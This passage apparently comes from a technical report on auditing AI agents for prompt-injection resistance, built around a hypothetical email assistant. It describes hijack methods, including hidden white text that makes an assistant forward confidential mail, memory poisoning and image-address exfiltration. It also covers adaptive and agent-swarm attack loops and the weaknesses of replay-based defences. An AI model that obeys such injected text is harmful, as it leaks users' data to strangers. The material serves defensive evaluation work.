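An agent's final message to the user can't replace the log because it may show no sign of a hijack, as Gibney found in a laboratory test in August 2026 (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). The model's written reasoning is also worth storing, although it may not give the real cause of a tool call.

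### Violations, incidents and simple rules

Suppose the log of one run contains these calls:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read today's inbox | Four mails, one of them from a vendor |
| 2 | Read this week's calendar | Appointments and free slots |
| 3 | Search all mail for "confidential" | 31 mails |
| 4 | Forward the 31 mails to an outside address | Sent |
| 5–8 | Reply to each of the four mails | Sent |

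This log alone is enough to refute the claim that the assistant never makes a harmful call. The auditor can also use it to reconstruct the incident. By searching the stored texts, the auditor can see that the outside address appears only in the white text of the vendor's email, which the assistant read in step 1. The auditor can then list the emails that were sent out and check whether other users' assistants read the same message.

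A program can check thousands of logs against a simple rule, such as "no mail to addresses outside this list". The program compares only the recipient with the list, so the attacker's wording can't affect the result. The list is hard to choose, because meeting requests often come from new people and a list of known contacts would flag much of the assistant's ordinary work. A better rule for this task would forbid forwarding and allow replies only to addresses that sent a meeting request that day. Step 4 breaks this rule. But an attacker who sends a meeting request gets their own address on the list, and a reply that gives them the user's entire calendar then passes the check. To catch that reply, the check would need a rule about what replies may contain, and somebody would have to decide whether "I'm free once the merger talks end on Thursday" reveals more than a free slot.

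### One run, and more than one explanation

Suppose the assistant reads the vendor's mail, ignores the white text and sends four ordinary replies. This log shows only that one wording failed once. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant resisted almost every unrefined email but complied in nearly every case once the attacker refined them, so logs from the unrefined emails alone would have shown almost no failures. A leak is even harder to find in a log, because detecting one requires two runs with different secrets.

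A log also may not show why the agent made a call. Suppose an email contains a genuine meeting request and a hidden line asking for the whole week's calendar, and the agent sends the calendar. The log would contain the same entry, "send calendar", whether the model obeyed the hidden line or judged that sending the week was the easiest way to arrange a meeting. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can distinguish what caused an action from what merely accompanied it by reading a finished transcript.

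Counting over many logs doesn't solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a public collection of 24,000 agent runs to study which kind of content leads agents into unsafe actions. The injected material had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify, but it also arrived that way in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure mostly reflected how the designers built the collection.

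### Months without an incident

Six months of logs with no broken rules are good evidence that an agent resists prompt injection only if capable attackers targeted it during those months. Surveys of the public web suggest that an agent could easily go that long without encountering one.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, had a language model classify the hits, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data and several to delete files, but these were crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32%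 between November 2025 and February 2026.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published a smaller study, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten injections on live sites, including one that fully specified a $5,000 payment. Some sites shared a template, which Sewani took as a sign of organised tooling, though site owners may have copied each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two studies, reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

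Even an agent with no defences could browse for a long time without an incident. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, about one in 100,000. An agent that read 10,000 of these pages at random would have roughly a one in ten chance of meeting an injection. In their 5,200 tests on 13 models, compliance was at most 8%, and that rate came from smaller models that received the page as plain text.

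These surveys probably understate the danger. Google and Forcepoint searched for known phrases, so they were bound to find mostly unsophisticated attacks. A message forged to look like the user's and placed in a quoted thread, which worked well against the email assistant, doesn't have to contain any such phrase. Google acknowledges that its search may miss uncommon patterns and that the archive leaves out most social media. The surveys also provide little information about email, where an attacker can choose the victim. The auditor could search the assistant's logs for attempted injections, but would have the same trouble recognising them. Sewani notes that the telltale phrases also appear in articles warning about injection, so a search also produces false alarms.

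### Harm outside the logged tools

Data can leave a system without the agent making a tool call to send it. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot only wrote an answer with the data in an image address, and the program that displayed the answer sent the data out when it fetched the image. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an attack on Copilot needed no click from the user.

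If the mail assistant's display program also loaded images, the same attack would leave an unremarkable list of calls: read the inbox, read the calendar, send four replies. These calls would pass every rule about recipients. To catch the attack, the operator would have to log the exact text of the final answer and the network requests of the surrounding software, including the display program. The log has to cover every channel the attacker can observe, and an operator who thinks only of tools will probably leave some of them out.

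The user can also carry out the harmful act. If an injection gets the assistant to recommend an expensive purchase and the user makes it, the payment never appears among the assistant's calls.

### Injections that act weeks later

Some assistants save notes between runs, such as preferences and contacts. If an attacker gets a false entry into this memory, the injection can take effect in a later run. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an August 2026 demonstration by Forcepoint in which a travel assistant read a web page with hidden text and saved a fake booking provider as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended that provider. According to Forcepoint, such entries can resurface months after the agent read the page.

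Suppose a stranger's email in March says that the facilitator has a new address, and the mail assistant saves the address. In May the user asks the assistant to send the facilitator the agenda. The May log shows a request, a memory lookup and an email to the saved address. Nothing in that run came directly from a stranger, so an auditor who reads only this log would find no injection. To trace the cause, the auditor needs a record of which run and which text each memory entry came from, and the operator must keep the March log as long as the entry is in use.

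Forcepoint recommends scoring entries for risk before the agent saves them. The software could then reject or quarantine a risky entry, mark it as untrusted, or ask the user. This gives the auditor an earlier point to check what the agent did. But a false address can look exactly like a real one, so the score would have to depend on the entry's source as well as its text.

### Replaying a run without the suspect text

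Counterfactual replay is an experiment to find out why a call happened. To test whether the vendor's white text caused the search for confidential mail in step 3, the auditor would:

1. restore the mailbox, calendar and memory as they were just before that call, with the same model version and settings;
2. keep the earlier calls exactly as the log records them;
3. remove the white text, or rewrite it so that it no longer gives an order, and change nothing else;
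4. have the model produce its next call; and
5. compare this call with the recorded one.

If the assistant doesn't run the search when the auditor removes the white text, but does when the auditor puts the text back, the text probably caused the search. Keeping the earlier calls fixed prevents small, harmless differences from adding up until the runs are no longer comparable. The auditor must also restore the assistant to a state from before the injection had any effect. If the white text had already made the assistant save a memory entry, deleting only the mail would leave that entry in place.

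AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, performs such a replay before each tool call takes effect. It rewrites outside content so that commands become third-person statements and claims that an action is necessary become weaker. What it tries to estimate is the content's *control effect* on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the content as it arrived, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability when the content can supply facts but no longer steer the agent. If the white text raised the probability of the search from 0.1% to 30%, the control effect would be ln 300, or about 5.7. These probabilities are generally unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard checks whether an equivalent call appears in the replay. A call to the same tool with identical arguments passes. If only the arguments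 differ, a second model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masks the user's request instead of the suspect text, replacing the request with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent makes a similar call in the real and masked runs, the call does not seem to depend on the user's request, and MELON raises an alarm. The agent may make an injected call earlier in the masked run because it has no user task to do first, so MELON compares each real call with all the masked run's calls so far. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one input at a time and checks whether some piece of untrusted content supports a sensitive call more than the user's request does.

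### Reported error rates

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four fixed styles of attack. With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also raised false alarms on nine ordinary tasks (9.28%), and when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. In all nine false alarms, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, but the assistant would still stop working for a user who says "do what the checklist in this file says".

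They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 72.73% of them, the attacker only needed the agent to include certain text in its answer, such as advice to buy something, so there was no tool call to compare. AttriGuard's aims exclude attacks of this kind.

In He and colleagues' tests, no static attack succeeded against AttriGuard on any of four models. When an attacker who knew the defence could revise the injection, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5. Other defences that had done well against static attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of attacks of this kind. AttriGuard's results are good for a live defence, though the models in both papers are no longer current. An auditor instead wants a reliable verdict on one call in one past run.

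### Randomness and missing state

A language model may produce a different call each time it reads the same text. Suppose the white text makes the assistant forward the confidential mail in 30% of runs. A single replay without the text would show no forwarding, but so would 70% of replays with it. The auditor therefore has to replay both versions many times. If the assistant forwards the mail in 6 of 20 replays with the text and in none of 20 without it, a difference at least that large in this direction would occur only about once in a hundred times if the text had no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach, resampling a step many times and comparing the distributions of outcomes. So far it has been validated only on synthetic cases in which the true cause was known.

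Fixing the model's random seed can make repeated runs unnecessary, but this does not always work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and the outputs differed in all four comparisons. On a system they ran themselves, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but it suggests that an auditor who depends on a hosted model should plan for repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Earlier research that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite found that this does not guarantee identical outputs either.

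Information missing from a saved state causes errors that are harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed procedure instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Since replays can agree with one another without matching the original run, the auditor has to compare an unedited replay with the recorded run.

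A replay of the mail assistant's run can also differ from the original for more ordinary reasons. If the user has cancelled a Tuesday appointment since the run, the assistant may offer Tuesday in a replay without the suspect mail, although it originally offered Wednesday. Unless the operator stored the old calendar, the auditor could wrongly attribute the change to the mail. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version, in which case the replay tests a different model.

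### Influence and authority

Even a perfect replay shows only what influenced a call, not whether that influence was proper. For example, if the auditor removes a genuine meeting request from the replay, the agent's reply disappears too, although the agent was right to send it.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured how much the source of a value affects whether an authorised action looks like an attack. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The user supplies the account number in one version, and the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool in the other, but the transfer is the same. They built 24 such pairs and scored each action with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's method, using two open models to compute the scores. With both models, the authorised action looked more like an attack in all 24 pairs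 when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change of source moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one. When they set the alarm threshold so that no authorised action triggered it, the score caught only 25.0% of unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

In a test on matched pairs of actions, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that blocked calls are more likely to be unauthorised. In complete runs on 14 other tasks, where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard still cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. It can therefore be useful as a defence, even though its decision on a single call is weak evidence of what the user authorised. The matched pairs were designed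 to be difficult, so the error rates may be lower in everyday use.

Injections that resemble the task are the hardest to detect by replay. Suppose the attacker sends a meeting request with an instruction to reply to a different address. Removing the mail removes the reply, as it would with an honest request. Rewriting the mail in the third person keeps the statement that replies go to that address, so the assistant may well use it again and the call passes. He et al. exclude cases where the user lets outside content fully determine the action or argument the attacker wants. They also exclude text-only attacks, and the two exclusions together removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. For the choice of recipient, "Answer today's meeting requests" probably falls under the first exclusion. The auditor would have to find out whether the address belongs to the person who asked for the meeting,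 for example by checking the user's contacts or asking that person.

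## What adversarial testing can show

An auditor can learn little from logs of ordinary use if no capable attacker has targeted the agent. With test access, the auditor can play the attacker, sending emails to a copy of the mail assistant and checking whether any of them gets it to forward the confidential correspondence. One success refutes the operator's claim, but thousands of failures are harder to interpret.

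### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is an injection that someone wrote before seeing the agent or defence under test. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, because the tester gives every agent the same collection of injections and counts the successes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injection in response to how the agent behaves. The attack runs as a loop:

1. propose one or more injections;
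2. run the agent on each of them;
3. score how close each run came to the attacker's goal; and
4. revise the most promising injections and start again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) finds a loop of this kind in four families of attack. Gradient methods use the target model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for injections that score well. Search methods have a language model rewrite the best candidates so far. Human attackers work by trial and error.

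The attacker uses the score to guide the search, so partial credit helps. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted and divides the other 0.6 among the arguments. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants the agent to log three particular health readings. A call with two readings right and one wrong scores 0.82, so the attacker learns that the wording nearly worked.

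*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning papers often use "adaptive" in a second sense, for an attacker who knows how the defence works, whether or not that attacker learns from repeated attempts. Such knowledge can help the attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON, the defence that reruns the agent with the user's request masked, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about the masked run and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the code.

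PIPETTE is a method for training agents against injection, and its tests show how far results from static and adaptive attacks can diverge. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for two models, each tested without special training and after each of two kinds of training against injection. The adaptive attack is a search with up to 248 attempts per case.

| Model | Training against injection | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
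|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the static figures average five attacks on 420 cases each, while the adaptive figures come from 40 cases. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. Comparisons within each column are fair, however. On Qwen3.6-27B, the static tests did not distinguish SecOPD from PIPETTE, while the adaptive search succeeded in 12 of the 40 cases against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE. The search had no information about how either defence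 worked, so PIPETTE's low figures hold for only one of the two meanings of "adaptive".

Other attackers show the same pattern. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, among the systems that rewrite injections for a given agent and do substantially better than static attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant is an extreme case.

### The inference from a failed search

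Suppose the auditor runs an adaptive attack on the mail assistant for a week and nothing works. To get from there to the operator's claim, the auditor would have to reason roughly as follows:

1. This attacker, with this budget, found no successful injection.
2. No real attacker is stronger.
3. The search covered every kind of attack that exists.

Therefore no successful injection exists.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only a slightly weaker conclusion, that real attackers are unlikely to find a successful injection with similar effort. A search can cover a kind of attack but miss the one wording that works, and an equally strong attacker may find it by luck. Most operators would accept the weaker conclusion, but each premise needs its own evidence.

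### What counts as finding nothing

The first premise depends on how the tester scores a run. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it scores above 0.99, which requires the right tool, exact numbers and almost identical text. An agent that logs a heart rate of 70 when the attacker asked for 64 therefore counts as having resisted, although it followed the attacker's instruction. This rule would be too generous for the mail assistant, because an injection that gets it to forward 30 of the 31 confidential mails could count as a failed attack, even though the operator's claim would be false.

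Many testers use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge as well as the agent. They checked their own successful attacks by hand. An auditor who wants to use failed attacks as evidence that the agent resists injection should also check a sample of those runs, since the judge may have missed a success.

An agent can also pass by doing very little. *RAISED* gives the example of Prompt Guard 2, a filter that deletes a whole tool response if it detects an injection. On AgentDojo, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the filter cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of attacked runs in which the agent finished the user's task from 64.0% to 42.9%. Training can also make an agent less capable. When the researchers doubled the length of one kind of training on a Nemotron model, attack success fell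 from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short programming problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4. The auditor should therefore check that the assistant still answers meeting requests while under attack.

Sometimes the search never gets going. The developers of RAISED tried an adaptive attack on their own defence with PISmith, a program that trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. PISmith writes a group of injections, gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and compares it with the rest of the group:

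*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Injections with a positive *A* become more likely, and those with a negative *A* less likely. If every injection fails, *r* and μ are both zero, so the attacker has nothing to learn from the comparison. In most of the RAISED tests, the reward stayed at exactly zero. When this happens, a test meant to be adaptive is little more than a static test of whatever the attacking model wrote at the start.

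A stalled search has at least two explanations. The defence may be very good, or the attacker may have started out too weak to succeed even once. PISmith can work against some models, since it broke 68.75% of 560 cases on an unprotected model with 4 billion parameters in the PIPETTE experiments. To tell which explanation applies, a tester can run the same attacker with the same settings on an undefended copy of the same model. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence for the defence. *RAISED* claims robustness only against static attacks, which is the right limit for results of this kind.

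He et al. foresee the same difficulty for PIPETTE. They trained their agents against a single round of attacks, and note that the trained agents resist so well that a second round of attack training might have too few successful attacks to start from. They also acknowledge that one round cannot reveal weaknesses that the training created.

### How strong the attacker was

The second premise has a poor record. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the twelve were mainly defences against jailbreaks, but those designed for prompt injection did no better:

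- Two defences that mark off untrusted text or repeat the user's request let through as few as 1% of static attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones.
- Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injections, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four separate detectors let through more than 90%, and the fourth 71%.

Nasr and colleagues succeeded with existing attack methods, which they tuned to each defence and gave more computing power. The models they tested are now old, so the success rates they reported don't describe current agents. The results are still strong evidence that failed attacks are a poor basis for trusting a defence, because a dozen research teams had tested their own defences, found few or no successful attacks, and wrongly concluded that the defences worked.

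Results for Meta-SecAlign depend heavily on the attacker. The search in the PIPETTE experiments used a small attacking model, with 4 billion parameters, and broke Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of cases. The difference in attackers may not explain the whole gap from 96%, because the tests also used different tasks. In addition, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in the PIPETTE tests completed only 29.9% of its ordinary tasks, and an agent that often fails at the user's task will probably often fail at the attacker's too.

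An attack can use many queries and still be weak. GCG, a well-known gradient method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens, yet Nasr and colleagues found current gradient methods unreliable. In June 2026, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr showed that optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger and more recent models, as Kurakin and colleagues report. If such an attack fails, the model may resist injection or the method may no longer suit models of its size, and a tester can't tell which from the number of queries.

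People have often done better than programs at breaking defences. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them competed against one program, but it shows that a defence can survive a good automated attack and still be breakable.

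*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on Gray Swan's public competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, so even the most resistant model failed many times.

Newer models look much better on the competition's attacks. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fell for less than 1% of them, and human testing seemed close to the point where it could no longer find differences between models. But these are old attacks replayed on new models, written by people who never saw how those models behave, so the attacks are static for them. The result shows that developers have dealt with the attacks people found earlier, but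 not how a new group of people would do against the new models.

### The agent-swarm study

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the apparent plateau was real. They generated 249 simulated tools in 53 domains and built 100 scenarios from them. In each scenario, the model works through a request from its user, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker controls some text in the last tool result. The attacker tries to make the model call a tool from an unrelated domain once, such as the one that logs health readings, and succeeds only if the model does so in its next turn.

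The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The agents saw the best attempts so far, left notes for each other, and started from a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In the main tests, they could not see the tested model's private reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters and injection defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so the results apply to the models and not to the products built on them.

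The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash in the first column and on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study, in the other two.

| Tested model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
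| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon also resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash, although another table in the study puts its resistance to 3.8 Flash at 99.1%. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the same method broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. An auditor who had only the three Flash models could have run 45,000 queries against Gemini 4 Argon, found almost nothing, and easily have reported that it resists prompt injection.

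The search would probably have broken more scenarios with a larger query budget. It broke 13 in the first 150 queries and 21 more in the next 170, so successes were not becoming rarer when the budget ran out.

Resistance also depends on what the attacker knows. When attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Gemini 4 Argon's private reasoning, Argon's resistance within 150 queries fell from 100% to 92%. Experience from earlier attacks made a bigger difference. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker normally worked from a fixed list of strategies, and the model resisted in 34% of scenarios. When the attacker instead started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked, the model resisted in only 5%, with the same query limit. Testers should therefore report both the query limit and whether the attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Kurakin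 and colleagues ran this comparison only on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a learning attacker might also have pushed Gemini 4 Argon's resistance below 66%.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals, such as logging health readings, because they wanted to measure only whether a model takes an attacker's text for an instruction. If the goal is malicious, a model may do so and still refuse because it recognises the harm. However, a well-aligned model might go along with a harmless request from a stranger and still refuse to forward confidential mail, in which case the study measures something less serious than vulnerability to attack. They also argue that an agent should not make unrelated calls in any case, and that an attacker could assemble harm from harmless steps. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to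 a ransomware attack.

The last point is plausible but untested here, because each scenario ended after one call. The objection is partly right. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests even from their real users, so the 34 broken scenarios do not mean that an attacker could get Gemini 4 Argon to do serious damage a third of the time. For the mail assistant, though, the most worrying calls are ones that look routine, so harmless goals are close to the right test. The test may even be too easy, because all the goals were unrelated to the user's task, and Gong and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept changes to the task they are already doing.

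The second premise can also be wrong in the operator's favour, because a tester may be stronger than any attacker the assistant will meet. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker the user's exact request and many attempts with feedback, and acknowledge that real attackers rarely have this information and risk discovery each time they fail. Someone who emails the mail assistant usually sees only its reply, or nothing. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can open an account and practise on their own copy. Injections developed against one model also work reasonably well on others, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Limiting how often strangers can write to a particular user therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

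### Which kinds of attack the search covered

An operator may cite a large number to support the third premise, for example by saying that the assistant has learned to resist thousands of attacks that once succeeded. A study by He and colleagues tested whether such numbers are good evidence. The researchers ran two attacking programs, PISmith and the similar RL-Hammer, on two small models and collected every injection that worked. They then trained the models on each collection in two ways, by imitation of correct behaviour and by reinforcement learning. Finally, they attacked the trained models with one static and two adaptive attacks not used in the training.

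On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After reinforcement learning, the most effective of the three attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

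The test had only 40 cases, so these results need some caution. The largest difference is 19 broken cases against 11. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two cases, and one of those favours the larger collection. The experiment does not show that more attacks make training worse, because PIPETTE's own attacking program found the most injections, 8,299 on the same model, and training on them gave the best defence in every comparison. It is more likely that the number of attacks matters less than their variety.

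He and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this. They had a language model describe the trick behind each successful injection, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and reduced each attacker's descriptions to a short list of recurring tricks. They then measured how well each list explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Qwen model, RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's attacker, which earned extra reward for tricks not yet on its list, reached about 0.6. These scores also came from a language model, and He and colleagues have not compared them with human judgement. Nor have they shown that lack of variety was the only cause.

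Both older programs had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack by playing against its other models, narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Rewarding an attacker for success does little to push it toward a second method once the first works.

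A search can therefore have a high success rate and still be narrow. In tests of ASPIRE, another system cited by Damianakis and Psounis, a search that kept refining what already worked succeeded in 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. An auditor might prefer the first search to learn whether the mail assistant can be broken, but would need the second to support the third premise.

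Damianakis and Psounis set out why omissions matter. Let *C* be the set of all kinds of attack and *S* the kinds that a test includes. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attacker who uses only kind *c*. Then

min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*.

An attacker can choose the agent's weakest point, so the figure that matters is the minimum over *C*. If a test leaves out the kind where the agent is weakest, its figure will be too high, however hard the attacker worked on the others.

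Even including a kind of attack in a test does not always show how well an agent resists it. In tests that Damianakis and Psounis cite from Google's report on Gemini 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood up to 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to imitating the formatting of a conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique, but apparently did not pursue it far enough.

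Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an attacker that works systematically through a published classification of injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer varieties. For each scenario, a language model writes an injection of every variety and then reworks the ones that fail. On AgentDojo, AutoPI found successful injections for more than 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%. The benchmarks that developers usually use to test defences include only two to four of the six classes.

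This gives the auditor a result for each technique, which is more useful than a count of attacks. But the list covers only techniques already described, so an agent that resists all of them could still be vulnerable to a new one. AutoPI also uses only one technique at a time, whereas the typical handwritten injection in the collections on which the classification is based combines three.

The classification also covers only how an attacker constructs the text, not what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the agent. The mail assistant's attacker might want a call the user never requested, a changed argument in a requested call, or a misleading sentence in the final answer. The text could arrive in an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a note the assistant saved weeks ago. Combining these three goals and four routes with 34 techniques gives 408 combinations, and allowing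 pairs of techniques adds 6,732. An auditor can test a few hundred combinations thoroughly but not several thousand, and so will have to choose among them. Given Gong and colleagues' results, changed arguments probably deserve priority.

### What a well-run test establishes

A successful injection is the most useful result. It refutes the operator's claim, and other people can check it by running the same email on the same version of the assistant. It doesn't matter whether a human or a program found it, or how many failures came first. If the injection needed information that no real attacker would have, such as the exact wording of the user's request, the operator can fairly say so. The auditor should then try to find a version that works without that information.

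When the search finds no successful attack, the auditor can still make a limited claim. For the mail assistant, it might read: "A swarm of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, with 320 attempts per scenario and no view of the assistant's reasoning, could not get this version to send mail to an unapproved address in any of 100 scenarios. The same swarm succeeded against the same model without its defences." The second sentence shows that the attacks did not fail merely because the swarm was broken. The auditor should add which techniques, goals and routes the swarm tried, and whether it knew how the defence worked. How well these 100 results predict the next scenario depends partly on how the auditor chose the scenarios.

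Such a claim gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. An attacker of similar ability who uses similar methods will probably need more than 320 attempts, which may be enough to discourage someone who wants to defraud one user. The claim is less reassuring if one successful email would work against every customer of a popular assistant, because the attacker then has reason to make far more attempts.

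Tests are also good for comparisons. If the auditor runs the same attacker with the same budget against two versions of the assistant, the result shows which one is harder for that attacker to break. The swarm's figures of 66% for Gemini 4 Argon and 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash are good evidence of progress between the two models, though neither figure measures safety. An operator can use the same kind of comparison to decide whether a new defence stops enough attacks to justify the tasks it leaves unfinished.

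The auditor has to repeat the test whenever the assistant changes, because an improvement in one place can cause a weakness in another. Damianakis and Psounis describe how Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted. An auditor who tested only tool results would have seen the improvement and missed the new weakness.

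The claim can also go out of date even if the assistant doesn't change. Kurakin and colleagues compared five models as attackers and found that those with higher scores on a separate test of hacking ability tended to write better injections. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but more capable models are very likely to be better attackers. A report that Gemini 4 Argon had resisted every attack by the best Flash model would have been accurate, or nearly so, but anyone with access to Gemini 4 Argon could have used it as the attacker and shown within 150 queries per scenario that it was still vulnerable.

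## How to read a reported attack success rate

An operator who hasn't commissioned an attack on the mail assistant will probably quote the model developer's published attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or scenarios in which the agent followed the injected instructions. The auditor needs to know what the developer counted, who attacked, which safeguards were on, and how strong a claim the number of trials can support.

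### What developers publish

The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 (both 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model. "Computer use" means that the model operates a graphical interface directly. The Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote in a competition, with goals such as stealing data or making payments.

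| Model and test | Attacker | Safeguards outside the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive program | Off | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive program | On | 9.7% at one attempt, 57.1% within 200 |
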